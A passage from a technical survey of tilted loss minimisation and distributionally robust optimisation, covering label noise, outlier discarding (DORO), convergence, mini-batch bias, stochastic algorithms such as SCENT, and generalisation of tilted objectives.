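| CVaR | 0.621 | 0.252 | 0.834 |
| GCE | 0.503 | 0.324 | 0.849 |
| Focal loss | 0.806 | 0.565 | 0.890 |
| TERM, two tilts | 0.836 | 0.778 | 0.900 |
| HAR | 0.817 | 0.800 | 0.867 |

The DRO-style method improved on ERM with clean labels but was by far the worst with shuffled ones, as expected. GCE, which resists wrong labels, gained little because it does nothing to help the rare class. HAR, the method of Cao and colleagues, beat TERM on the rare class by a margin about the size of the uncertainty, and its overall accuracy was lower. In a variant where the shuffled labels came from three of ten simulated annotators, tilting by annotator and class raised TERM's rare-class accuracy to 0.806.

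The tilt was −2 within classes and 50 across classes, but the across-class tilt was only 0.1 for the original 1:4 ratio. Choosing the tilts therefore requires a good estimate of how rare the rare class is. The method also depends on most labels within each class being right, because the given labels define the groups.

The second test, on CIFAR-10, used label errors that follow a pattern. Its set-up, from Cao and colleagues, swaps 40% of the labels between cats and dogs and between trucks and cars, and keeps only a tenth of the images in those four classes. HAR reached an accuracy of 0.635 on these classes, compared with 0.585 for TERM and 0.529 for ERM. On the clean, common classes, TERM scored 0.913, below ERM at 0.944 and HAR at 0.943.

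HAR does better here by adjusting the strength of regularisation instead of the weights. Cao and colleagues observe that rare examples need high weights and mislabelled ones need low weights, but both benefit from stronger regularisation. HAR first trains an ordinary model to estimate the error rate $I$ of each class. It then trains a second model with a penalty on how sharply the loss responds to small changes inside the network. The penalty on each class is proportional to $I^{3/5}/q^{2/5}$, where $q$ is the class's share of the data, so a class with a tenth as many examples and five times the error rate gets about 6.6 times the penalty. A uniform penalty, at its best strength, reached only 0.539 on the noisy classes. HAR trains twice, and each step takes more computation, while TERM took as long as ERM.

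### Discarding the worst losses first

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) weights training examples using only their losses, but does not always give a higher loss more weight. In each batch, it discards the fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples with the highest losses and applies CVaR or chi-square DRO to the rest. Suppose that in a batch of 100 examples, one has a loss of 10, nine have a loss of 2 and ninety have a loss of 0.2. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 2.8, and over a third of it comes from the example with a loss of 10. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, DORO discards that example and the result is about 1.84, nearly all of it from the nine examples with a loss of 2.

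DORO works if wrong labels have higher losses than rare examples. If rare examples have higher losses, DORO discards examples from the group it is meant to protect, and it can discard the whole group if the group's share of the data is below $\varepsilon$.

On COMPAS, CVaR and chi-square DRO were erratic and less accurate than ERM. To show that outliers were the problem, Zhai and colleagues removed the 1,000 training examples, out of 5,049, that an ordinary model fitted worst, and both methods became stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made them erratic again but hardly affected ERM. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that they may also have removed correct but rare cases. Their main results, in percent, are for the worst-performing of several overlapping groups.

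| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Chi-square DRO with DORO | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

DORO helped in every case, though several gains are within the margin of error. Training needed no group labels, but Zhai and colleagues used them to choose the best model and settings, and found no satisfactory way to choose without them. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell when $\varepsilon$ was too large and peaked at $\varepsilon = 0.005$, which they suspect is the dataset's true error rate. Accuracy may also have peaked there because the smallest group made up only about 0.8% of the data, so a larger $\varepsilon$ could discard most of it.

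They also prove a guarantee. If the average squared loss on clean data never exceeds $\sigma^2$, the worst group's loss is at most three times the DORO objective or

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

whichever is larger, where $\alpha$ is the share of the smallest group. For a group of 2% and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the second quantity is about $15\sigma$, which is too high to be useful. The guarantee is weakest for the small groups that need it most.

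Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that corrupted training data and a later change in the population are separate problems. They criticise combining outlier removal with objectives such as CVaR, which amplify extreme points. They model the population change as an adversary that shifts examples slightly instead of reweighting them, and they estimate averages with a method that resists outliers. For linear models with suitable losses, their error grows only with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, even if someone inspects the data before corrupting it. But guarding against small shifts without group labels did not protect the worst group in Konti and colleagues' census comparison.

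*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) extends DORO's approach to models that predict how long patients will survive. The usual loss for these models compares patients with one another, so there is no separate loss for each patient to sort. The method instead adjusts two sets of weights during training, one to play down suspected outliers and one to emphasise the worst-served patients among the rest. Each model's score is the share of patient pairs it ranks in the right order, and guessing gives 0.5. On breast cancer data with altered survival times for 2% of the patients, the worst group's score was 0.613 with this method, 0.574 with chi-square DRO and 0.501 with a standard model. On a second dataset the scores were 0.631, 0.626 and 0.618, and these differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Unlike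 Zhai and colleagues, Kim and colleagues chose their settings without group labels, using the loss on the worst-predicted patients in held-out data.

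## How are tilted objectives optimised, and how does the tilt affect convergence?

Tilting gives each example a weight that changes whenever the model does, so the training algorithm must keep updating the weights. A large positive tilt makes the gradient change abruptly, which requires small steps. Weights estimated from a small batch of examples are also biased, and processing all the data at every step is too slow for a large network.

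### Curvature

The Hessian of a function is the table of its second derivatives. It gives the curvature in every direction, meaning how fast the slope rises as the parameters move that way. Write $g_i$ and $H_i$ for the gradient and Hessian of the loss on example $i$, and $g = \sum_i w_i g_i$ for the gradient of the tilted loss. Differentiating the tilted weights gives $\nabla w_i = t\,w_i\,(g_i - g)$. The product rule then gives

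$$\nabla^2 R(t;\theta) = \sum_i w_i H_i + t\sum_i w_i\,(g_i - g)(g_i - g)^\top$$

The first sum is the weighted average of the examples' Hessians. The second is the weighted covariance of their gradients, which measures how much the gradients differ. A covariance matrix is positive semidefinite, so a positive tilt never reduces curvature, and the tilted loss is convex if every example's loss is. A negative tilt subtracts curvature, and if it subtracts enough, the objective is no longer convex.

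Suppose a single number $\theta$ has to fit two measurements, −1 and +1, under squared loss. Each loss has a curvature of 2, and the gradients differ by 4 at every $\theta$. At $\theta = 0$ the weights are equal and the variance of the gradients is 4, so the tilted loss has a curvature of $2 + 4t$, which is 2 under ERM ($t = 0$) and 42 at $t = 10$. At $t = -2$ the curvature is −6, so $\theta = 0$ is a local maximum, with minima close to −1 and +1. The single minimum splits in two when $t$ falls below −0.5.

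Li and colleagues prove that the highest curvature of the tilted objective grows in proportion to $t$ for large positive tilts. For negative tilts it never exceeds the highest curvature of any single example's loss. Whatever the tilt, the gradient is a weighted average of the examples' gradients, so it is never longer than the longest of them. A large positive tilt makes the gradient change over a shorter distance. In the example with two measurements at $t = 10$, the slope goes from about −2 to about +2 as $\theta$ moves from −0.1 to 0.1.

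### Step size and number of steps

A step size that works for ERM can therefore fail under a tilt. With a step size of 0.5, ERM moves from $\theta = 1$ to the best value, 0, in one step. At $t = 10$ the slope at $\theta = 1$ is 4 instead of 2, because the measurement at −1 has almost all the weight. The same step size then moves $\theta$ to −1, where the slope is −4, and the next step moves it back to 1, so $\theta$ keeps alternating between the two values.

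Li and colleagues give a step size that always works when every loss has a curvature between two positive constants, $\beta_{\min}$ and $\beta_{\max}$. It is $1/(C_1 + C_2 t)$, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ do not depend on $t$. If no example's gradient is longer than $L$, one can take $C_1 = \beta_{\max}$ and $C_2 = L^2$. After $k$ steps on the full data, the excess over the lowest tilted loss is at most

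$$\left(1 - \frac{\beta_{\min}}{C_1 + C_2 t}\right)^k$$

times its starting value. With the two measurements, $\beta_{\min} = C_1 = 2$, and $C_2 = 4$ is enough. The bound guarantees a thousandfold reduction of the excess after 18 steps at $t = 1$, 142 steps at $t = 10$ and 1,386 steps at $t = 100$. For large tilts, the number of steps grows in proportion to $t$.

This also shows how long it takes to minimise the largest loss with a large tilt. The tilted loss is within $\log N / t$ of the maximum, so coming within 0.01 of the best possible maximum on a million examples needs a tilt of about 1,400. By the same bound, that takes hundreds of times as many steps as a tilt of 1.

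The same rate holds for some non-convex losses, provided that for every weighting of the examples the squared gradient is at least proportional to the excess loss. For smooth non-convex losses in general, Li and colleagues bound the average squared gradient over $K$ steps by

$$\frac{2\,\beta(t)\,\bigl(R_{\text{start}} - R_{\min}\bigr)}{K}$$

where $\beta(t)$ is $C_1 + C_2 t$ for a positive tilt and $\beta_{\max}$ for a negative one. Under a negative tilt, the guarantee on the gradient does not get worse as the tilt gets stronger. In their applications with negative tilts, TERM ran for the same number of steps as ERM. But the gradient is also zero at a false minimum, such as the outlier at 10 among four measurements, so a fast guarantee of this kind does not ensure a good model.

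### Lowering the tilt from zero

To avoid false minima, Li and colleagues start at $t = 0$, lower the tilt smoothly and continue from the current solution at each stage. They observed that the solutions moved continuously, but they have not proved that this always happens.

The schedule for lowering the tilt can change the solution as well as the speed of convergence. Take the measurements −1, 0, 1, 10 and 10. ERM gives the mean, 4. As the tilt falls from 0, the minimum moves to 3.2 at $t = -0.01$, 1.4 at $t = -0.02$ and 0.05 at $t = -0.05$, then stays close to 0 until $t = -2$. Gradual lowering therefore ends near the three measurements that lie close together, although 10 has the lowest tilted loss at $t = -2$. If the 10s are errors, the schedule gives a better estimate than exact minimisation would. The final tilt alone therefore does not fully specify the method.

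### Why small batches mislead

A random batch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of an average loss, but not of a tilted loss, because the tilted gradient is a ratio. *Multilevel Stochastic Gradient Descent for Risk-Averse PDE-Constrained Optimization* (2026) writes it for entropic risk as the expectation of the exponential times the gradient, divided by the expectation of the exponential alone. A batch gives an unbiased estimate of each expectation, but the ratio of the two estimates is biased.

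The effect is large for the losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0 at $t = 1$. The table shows averages over all batches of each size.

| Batch size | Average tilted loss | Average weight on the loss of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| 4 (all the data) | 1.02 | 0.67 |

With a batch size of one, as when data arrive one at a time, training reduces to ordinary ERM whatever the tilt. Larger batches bring the expected batch objective closer to the true objective. For positive tilts, it approaches from below, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms.

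The shortfall can be very large in a large dataset. In the earlier case of 999 examples with a loss of 0.2 and one with a loss of 10, the high-loss example gets 95% of the weight on the full data at $t = 1$. With batches of 100, it is absent from nine batches in ten, so its average weight is only about 10%. In general, no example's average weight can exceed the batch size $B$ divided by $N$, the same cap as CVaR at $\alpha = 1/B$. Small batches therefore limit the damage from a wrong label, but they also weaken the emphasis on a rare case that matters.

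How large a batch has to be depends on how unequal the exponentials are. A useful measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{average of } e^{2t f_i}}{(\text{average of } e^{t f_i})^2}$$

which is 1 when all the losses are equal and never more than $N$. For large batches drawn with replacement, the average tilted loss of a batch falls short by about $(\kappa - 1)/(2tB)$. The four losses have a $\kappa$ of 1.93 at $t = 1$, so batches of 100 would fall short by about 0.005.

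If the losses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, then $\kappa = e^{t^2}$. Keeping the shortfall to 0.01 requires a batch size of about 86 at $t = 1$, about 1,300 at $t = 2$ and about 135,000 at $t = 3$. The tilt therefore affects training on batches much more than training on the full data, where the number of steps grows only in proportion to $t$.

### A running estimate of the average exponential

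A single batch is too small to estimate the average exponential, so the stochastic algorithm of Li and colleagues keeps a running estimate, $\hat Z$, over many successive batches.

1. Set $\hat Z$ to the average of $e^{tf}$ over the training data.
2. Draw a batch, compute its losses and gradients, and average its exponentials to get $Z_B$.
3. Replace $\hat Z$ with $(1-\lambda)\hat Z + \lambda Z_B$, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1.
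4. Give each example in the batch the weight $e^{tf}/\hat Z$.
5. Average the weighted gradients over the batch, take a step against the result, and return to step 2.

If $\hat Z$ is exact, even a batch of one gives the right gradient on average. For the four losses, $\hat Z$ should be 2.77, and the examples get weights of 0.40, 0.44, 0.49 and 2.67 when they are drawn, which are four times the tilted weights. With $\lambda = 1$, the method ignores earlier batches, so the full bias from using a single batch returns. With a very small $\lambda$, the estimate lags behind the changing model.

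Using the same batch in steps 3 and 4 leaves some bias. Suppose $\hat Z$ starts at the exact value, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and batches have one example. Drawing the example with loss 2.0 raises $\hat Z$ to 3.23 just before the algorithm computes that example's weight, so its average weight is 0.57 instead of 0.67. If a separate batch updates $\hat Z$, every example's average weight is too large by the same 0.8%, so the average step has the right direction and is only slightly too long. Li and colleagues use two independent batches in their convergence proof for this reason, but they found that one batch worked about as well in practice and took less computation.

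For strongly convex objectives and batches of one, they prove that the expected squared distance from the best parameters falls like $V_t/k$ after a warm-up period. But $V_t$ contains the factor

$$e^{\,2t\,(f_{\max} - f_{\min})}$$

where $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$ are bounds on the losses. If losses range over 1.9, as in the four-example case, the factor is 45 at $t = 1$, about 2,000 at $t = 2$ and about $3 \times 10^{16}$ at $t = 10$. The warm-up can also grow exponentially with the tilt.

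In Li and colleagues' fair PCA test, with the best step size for each tilt, training slowed as $t$ rose, but not exponentially, and they suspect that the exponential factor comes from their method of proof. That test is weak evidence about batches, because it has only two groups and an algorithm can compute both losses in full at every step. A better reason to doubt the factor is that it covers the worst case for any losses in the range. For the four losses at $t = 10$, the ratio $\kappa$, which measures the noise in estimating the average exponential, is only about 4.

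### Larger batches and multilevel estimates

Another option is to keep the simple batch method but use larger batches, which Daniel Levy and colleagues analysed for DRO in 2020. Reaching an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ on a convex problem takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps with batches of $1/\varepsilon$ examples, or $1/\varepsilon^3$ examples in all. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 steps with batches of 100.

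Gupte and colleagues instead increase the batch size, using $k$ samples at step $k$, so that the bias fades. They tested this by choosing a portfolio under entropic risk. Their 500 steps used about 125,000 samples, and the last 150 used half of them.

A multilevel estimate, which Levy and colleagues also studied, removes the bias without needing a large batch at every step. It writes the full tilted loss as the average loss on single examples plus a series of corrections for larger batches. For the four losses, the single-example value is 0.65, and the corrections from size 1 to size 2 and from size 2 to size 4 are 0.18 and 0.19, which gives a total of 1.02. At each step the algorithm draws one example. With probability 1/2 it also draws a pair and adds twice the difference between the pair's tilted loss and the average of its two losses. With probability 1/4 it uses all four examples, splits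 them into two pairs, and adds four times the difference between the tilted loss of all four and the average of the pairs' tilted losses. The multipliers cancel the probabilities, so the expected value is exactly the full tilted loss.

Each level adds one example to the average number used per step, so a dataset of about a million examples, which needs 20 levels, uses 21 examples a step on average. But the steps are noisy, because rare corrections are multiplied by a huge factor. The corrections start to shrink fast enough only when batches are much larger than $\kappa$, so this method too becomes harder to use as the tilt grows.

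### Corrections to the running estimate

Using a running estimate is an example of compositional optimisation, which minimises a function of an average, here the logarithm of the average exponentiated loss. Mengdi Wang and colleagues gave a general algorithm in 2017, and Qi Qi and colleagues applied the idea to DRO with a KL penalty at about the same time as Li and colleagues developed TERM. The early guarantees for convex problems were worse than those for large batches, requiring on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ examples, or $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ under stronger assumptions.

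The estimate averages over past models, so it lags behind the current one. Chen, Sun and Yin (2020), in *Solving Stochastic Compositional Optimization is Nearly as Easy as Solving Stochastic Optimization*, correct for this by evaluating each batch under both the previous and current models, then shifting the old estimate by the difference before averaging in the new batch. Their method uses a fixed batch size and converges at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent on an average loss.

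### Making the estimate a parameter

Another approach avoids the logarithm of an average by using the form of the tilted loss that Gupte and colleagues study, a minimum over a single number $c$:

$$R(t;\theta) = \min_c \left\{ c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{e^{\,t(f_i - c)} - 1}{t} \right\}$$

An algorithm can therefore minimise over $\theta$ and $c$ together. Everything inside the braces is an ordinary average, so a batch of any size gives an unbiased gradient. If the losses are convex, the joint problem is convex too.

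In practice, the exponentials make plain gradient steps unstable. For the four losses at $t = 10$, the best $c$ is 1.86. If $c$ starts at the average loss, 0.65, and the algorithm draws the example with a loss of 2.0, it multiplies that example's gradient by $e^{13.5}$, or about 730,000. At the best $c$, it would multiply the gradient by about 4. The curvature in $c$ changes by a similar factor, so a step size that is safe at the start is far too small near the solution.

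Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Aware Efficient Algorithm for Compositional Entropic Risk Minimization*, propose an algorithm called SCENT that keeps the joint problem but changes how the extra number moves. They minimise the objective for the drawn example plus a penalty on the distance from the old value, and they measure this distance on an exponential scale that fits the problem. The solution has a closed form. In terms of $\hat Z = e^{tc}$, it is

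$$\hat Z_{\text{new}} = (1-\lambda)\hat Z + \lambda\, e^{tf}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{a\hat Z}{1 + a\hat Z}$$

where $a$ is a step size. This is the running average of Li and colleagues with a $\lambda$ that depends on the current estimate. With $a = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is 0.09 when $\hat Z$ is 1 and 0.5 when $\hat Z$ is 10, so an estimate that is too high comes down quickly. Since the new value is an average of the old estimate and the new exponential, $c$ always stays between the lowest and highest losses. In the example above, a plain gradient step of size 0.1 on $\log \hat Z$ would move it from 6.5 to about 73,000, while the SCENT step moves it to 19.99. The best value is 18.6.

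An infinite $a$ makes $\lambda = 1$, which gives the plain batch method. Wei and colleagues argue that small batches fail there mainly because nothing smooths out the noise. Setting $a$ in inverse proportion to $\hat Z$ gives a fixed $\lambda$, as in the older compositional method. They prove that SCENT reaches accuracy $\varepsilon$ on convex problems with on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, and that the older method matches this when the outer function is a logarithm. Earlier proofs had given the older method a worse rate than it actually achieves.

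They report that SCENT consistently beat existing methods on classification with hundreds of thousands of classes, matching images to text, ranking rare positive cases and DRO. Many of these tasks have a separate logarithm for each training example, so the algorithm has to maintain thousands of estimates. TERM is an easier case because it needs only one estimate.

### Capping the exponential

Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, change the objective instead of the algorithm. They replace the exponential $e^{x}$ in the joint problem, where $x = t(f_i - c)$, with

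$$\frac{1}{\rho}\log\left(1 + \rho\,e^{x}\right)$$

for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. This is a rescaled version of a function called softplus. It is close to $e^x$ when $x$ is small and grows only linearly when $x$ is large, so no example can get more than $1/\rho$ times the equal weight. In the worst-case view of the tilted loss, this amounts to replacing the KL divergence with a similar measure that they call the Safe KL divergence, which forbids larger weights. CVaR at $\alpha = \rho$ has the same cap, though it lacks the smooth weighting below it.

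The approximation never exceeds the exact value. For the four losses at $t = 1$, it is 0.92 at $\rho = 0.1$ and 1.008 at $\rho = 0.01$, compared with an exact value of 1.018. The error is about $\rho\kappa/(2t)$ when $\rho$ is small.

For convex losses, they prove that after $K$ stochastic gradient steps the average of the parameters along the way satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[F(\bar\theta) - F_{\min}\right] \;\le\; \frac{D\sqrt{M^2+1}}{\rho\sqrt{K}} + 2\rho\,\kappa_{\max}$$

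Here $F$ is $t$ times the exact tilted loss, $D$ measures the distance from the starting point to the solution, $M$ limits the size of the gradients of $tf$, and $\kappa_{\max}$ is the largest $\kappa$ of any candidate model. The first term is the error from taking finitely many steps, and the second is the error from changing the objective. A smaller $\rho$ reduces the second term but raises the first. With the best $\rho$ for each $K$, the bound shrinks like $K^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps.

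The theorem requires $\rho$ to be below $1/(2\kappa_{\max})$. For the 999 ordinary examples and the one with a loss of 10, $\kappa$ is about 900 at $t = 1$, so $\rho$ would have to be below about 0.0006 and the factor $1/\rho$ would exceed 1,700. The formula avoids the exponential constants of other analyses, but the problem is still hard when the losses are very unequal. In such a case a user might prefer a larger $\rho$, even though it changes the objective, because a firm limit on the weight of one example can itself be useful.

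The table compares the guarantees for a convex problem with one logarithm, without constants.

| Method | Batch size | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Batch tilted loss | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon^3$ |
| Running average, early analysis | fixed | $1/\varepsilon^{4}$ |
| Running average, analysis by Wei and colleagues | fixed | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| SCENT | fixed | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Softplus, best $\rho$ for each $\varepsilon$ | fixed | $1/\varepsilon^4$ |

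The constants can matter more than the powers of $\varepsilon$, because some of them grow exponentially with the tilt.

### A better constant, found by AI agents

Those constants improved in November 2026. *LongTails* (Tyurin, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents search for optimisation algorithms with better guarantees. A person or an agent specifies the problem, the information an algorithm may use and the accuracy it must reach. One agent then looks for a method and a proof, and another reviews the result. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verifies that some algorithm meets the stated budget. The system has produced more than 100 new results.

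Tyurin and colleagues give a new guarantee for the problem that SCENT solves. Let $\Delta$ be the tilt multiplied by the range of the losses. By their calculation, SCENT's guarantee requires a number of examples that can grow like $e^{2\Delta}/\varepsilon^2$. Theirs requires a number that grows like $e^{\Delta}/\varepsilon^2$ when $\kappa$ is moderate and $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-\Delta}$. They give a family of problems with $\kappa = 2$ for which their guarantee requires fewer examples by a factor of $e^{\Delta}$.

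With a range $\Delta$ of 1.9 and $t = 1$, the largest possible saving is a factor of 6.7, and it requires only $\varepsilon$ below 0.15. With $\Delta = 10$ the saving could reach 22,000, but only for $\varepsilon$ below 0.00005, an accuracy few people would need. The new bound can also be worse than the old one. If all the exponentials are equal, its term for tracking the estimates grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$, which matters when there are very many estimates. The dependence on the tilt is still exponential. Both bounds are upper limits on the number of examples, so we can't tell from them how long training takes on a typical problem.

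### Updating group weights

When there are only a few groups, an algorithm can store a weight for each one. The usual algorithm for group DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, picks a group at random, draws examples from it and computes their loss $\ell$. It multiplies the group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. Then it takes a gradient step on those examples, with the gradient scaled by the group's weight. For convex losses, the error after $k$ steps shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$, with a constant that grows with the number of groups.

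Small batches do much less harm here because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the noisy losses of successive batches average out before they affect the weights. A batch tilted loss instead exponentiates the noisy losses before averaging them. However, a group's weight reflects its losses throughout training, so it can adjust slowly when the worst group changes.

For two-level tilting, Li and colleagues keep an estimate $\hat R_g$ of each group's tilted loss and sample group $g$ with probability proportional to its size times $e^{t\hat R_g}$. They then draw a batch from that group and weight its examples with the inner tilt. Sampling replaces the group weights, so the outer tilt never multiplies a gradient by a huge factor. For the groups with shares of 98% and 2% and losses of 0.10 and 2.00, a tilt of 1 raises the small group's probability of being sampled from 2% to 12%.

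At large tilts, the algorithm rarely picks a group whose estimate is too low, so it rarely corrects that estimate. This problem is most likely early in training because all the estimates start at zero. When there are few groups, Li and colleagues suggest avoiding it by drawing a batch from every group at each step and weighting the gradients instead.

### Overflow and running time

Computers store numbers up to a fixed size, and exponentials reach it quickly. The largest number in the common 32-bit format is about $e^{88.7}$, so a loss of 2 at a tilt of 50 overflows. In the 16-bit format that many neural networks use, the limit is 65,504, and a loss of 1.2 at a tilt of 10 is already too much. The remedy is to subtract the largest loss $M$ before exponentiating and add it back afterwards:

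$$R(t;\theta) = M + \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{\,t(f_i - M)}\right)$$

For a positive tilt, every exponent is now zero or negative, so nothing overflows. Terms that round to zero are too small to matter. At $t = 1000$, the four losses give a tilted loss of 1.9986, although $e^{2000}$ far exceeds even the 64-bit limit of about $e^{709.8}$.

With negative tilts, the exponentials can become too small rather than too large. For the measurements 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1490, the squared losses at the mean are all above 87,000, so at $t = -2$ every exponential rounds to zero and the formula requires the logarithm of zero. Subtracting the smallest loss instead of the largest prevents this, because one of the exponentials then equals 1.

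The running estimate needs the same care, so the algorithms store its logarithm. For SCENT the update of $\nu = \log \hat Z$ is

$$\nu_{\text{new}} = \nu + \log\left(1 + a\,e^{tf}\right) - \log\left(1 + a\,e^{\nu}\right)$$

and software can evaluate each logarithm without computing the large exponential inside it.

A tilted step takes about as long as an ordinary one. The algorithm computes the losses of a batch, turns them into weights, treats the weights as constants and computes the gradient of the weighted sum in a single pass, as in ERM. The only additional storage is the running estimate, or one estimate per group. Any extra time comes mainly from taking more steps. In all the applications that Li and colleagues tried, TERM took at most two to three times as long as ERM. Some specialised alternatives scale much worse with the number of features. CRR, the method for regression with corrupted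 answers, takes time proportional to its cube, and the existing minimax method for fair PCA uses a type of optimisation that quickly becomes slow as it grows.

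## Do the benefits hold on new data, and how should the tilt be chosen?

A builder can train with a tilted loss for two reasons. One is to lower the population risk, which is the plain average loss on fresh examples, for instance by keeping a few corrupted examples from distorting the fit. The other is to lower the tilted loss itself, or some other measure of the worst losses, on fresh examples. Training data give a much better estimate of the average loss than of the worst losses.

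### Extreme losses are hard to estimate

Suppose a randomly drawn example has a loss of 10 with probability 1/1,000 and a loss of 0.2 otherwise. The population risk is 0.210, the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 0.298 and the entropic risk at $t = 1$ is 3.15. The table shows the estimates that a training set of 1,000 examples would give.

| High losses in the sample | Chance | Average | CVaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Tilted loss, $t = 1$ |
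|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.210 | 0.298 | 3.15 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.220 | 0.396 | 3.81 |

The average is nearly right in every row. The tilted loss is close to its true value in some samples, but in more than a third of them it does not reflect the high losses at all. CVaR is off by at most 0.1 in these rows because it caps the weight of any one example.

With larger tilts, even rarer losses can affect the entropic risk. If a loss of 2 occurs once in 100 million examples and all other losses are 0, the entropic risk at $t = 10$ is 0.18, yet 99% of samples of a million examples have a tilted loss of 0.

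The entropic risk of some losses is infinite. For example, if a regression model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, its squared losses have infinite entropic risk at every tilt of 0.5 or more. At these tilts even the best possible model has infinite entropic risk, so it cannot be used to rank models, although the tilted loss of any training set is finite. Between 0.25 and 0.5 the entropic risk is finite, but the exponentials of the tilted losses have infinite variance, so their average converges slowly as the data grow. If the losses follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a value falls only like a power of that value, the entropic risk is infinite at every positive tilt.

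Aminian and colleagues prove guarantees for positive tilts only when the loss has a fixed upper limit $M$. The gap between the tilted loss on training data and on new data then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, as it does for the average loss. But the exponentiated losses can range from 1 to $e^{tM}$, so the constant multiplying this rate can grow exponentially with the tilt $t$. This is less of a problem when tilting the average losses of groups, because an average over many examples is seldom extreme. For checking a model on new data, CVaR or the average loss of each group is more dependable than the tilted loss at a large $t$.

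### When a variance penalty lowers the population risk

A positive tilt might still lower the population risk, because a small one acts like a penalty on the variance of the losses. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, worked out when such a penalty helps. They start from a known type of bound. With high probability, every candidate model satisfies

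$$F(\theta) \;\le\; F_N(\theta) + C_1\,\frac{\sigma(\theta)}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{C_2}{N}$$

where $F$ is the population risk, $F_N$ is the training average, $\sigma(\theta)$ is the standard deviation of the model's losses, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The training average is a more reliable guide for a model whose losses vary little. It therefore makes sense to minimise the average plus a multiple of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$.

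This sum is hard to minimise because the standard deviation is generally not convex in the parameters, even when every loss is. Duchi and Namkoong instead use chi-square DRO with a radius of $2\rho/N$ for some constant $\rho$. If the losses vary enough, its worst-case loss is exactly the average plus $\sigma\sqrt{2\rho/N}$, and it is convex whenever the losses are. The tilt that gives nearly the same weights is $\sqrt{2\rho/N}/\sigma$. With $\rho = 3$, 10,000 examples and a standard deviation of 1, this tilt is 0.024, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The theory of variance penalties therefore supports much smaller tilts than the values of 2 to 200 used in most of the fairness experiments.

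This example shows how the penalty can help. Suppose we estimate a single number $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and 45% of observations are 1, 45% are −1 and 10% are 0. The loss is $|\theta - x| - |x|$. Subtracting $|x|$ does not change which $\theta$ has the lowest average, but it makes every loss 0 at the best value, $\theta = 0$. Now suppose a sample of 100 contains 51 ones, 39 minus ones and 10 zeros. ERM gives $\theta = 1$, where the training average is −0.02 but the population risk is 0.1. The losses at $\theta = 1$ have a standard deviation of 1, so with $\rho = 3$ the penalty is 0.24, and the robust objective is lowest at $\theta = 0$. ERM gives 1 or −1 instead of 0 in about a quarter of samples of this size.

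Duchi and Namkoong analyse a version in which the share of zeros is $1/\sqrt{N}$. ERM then has a fixed chance of ending up at least $1/\sqrt{N}$ above the best population risk, while their method stays within $45 \log N / N$ of that risk with high probability. Their bound shrinks faster, but it only drops below $1/\sqrt{N}$ at around 330,000 examples, and they admit that the example is contrived.

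It works because the best model's losses do not vary at all. In general, the population risk of the penalised solution is at most the lowest value of $F + 2\sigma\sqrt{2\rho/N}$ over all models, plus a term proportional to $\rho/N$. If the losses of every good model vary a lot, this is no better than the usual guarantee for ERM. The penalty can also do harm, because it moves the solution towards parameters with less variable losses. With plenty of data, this adds an amount proportional to $\rho/N$ to the population risk. In linear regression with normal noise and a correct model, that added risk disappears, but ERM is already essentially optimal there, so the penalty brings no benefit. In a network that interpolates, the training losses have almost no variance to penalise.

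On real data, the benefit went mainly to rare classes. Duchi and Namkoong used the HIV dataset that Li and colleagues later adapted, in which the enzyme cuts 1,360 of the 6,590 protein fragments. With $\rho = 10{,}000$, the error on new fragments that the enzyme cuts fell from 18.8% under ERM to 14.7%, while the error on the other fragments rose from 3.2% to 3.3%. The overall error fell from 6.4% to 5.7%.

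However, the average log loss on new fragments rose from 0.17 to 0.30. Duchi and Namkoong say they cannot explain why the errors fell while the loss rose. The model may have become less confident about easy fragments, which raises the log loss without changing the answers. A $\rho$ this large lets the adversary raise the average loss by up to 1.8 standard deviations, which puts a strong emphasis on hard examples and is more than a small correction for sampling error.

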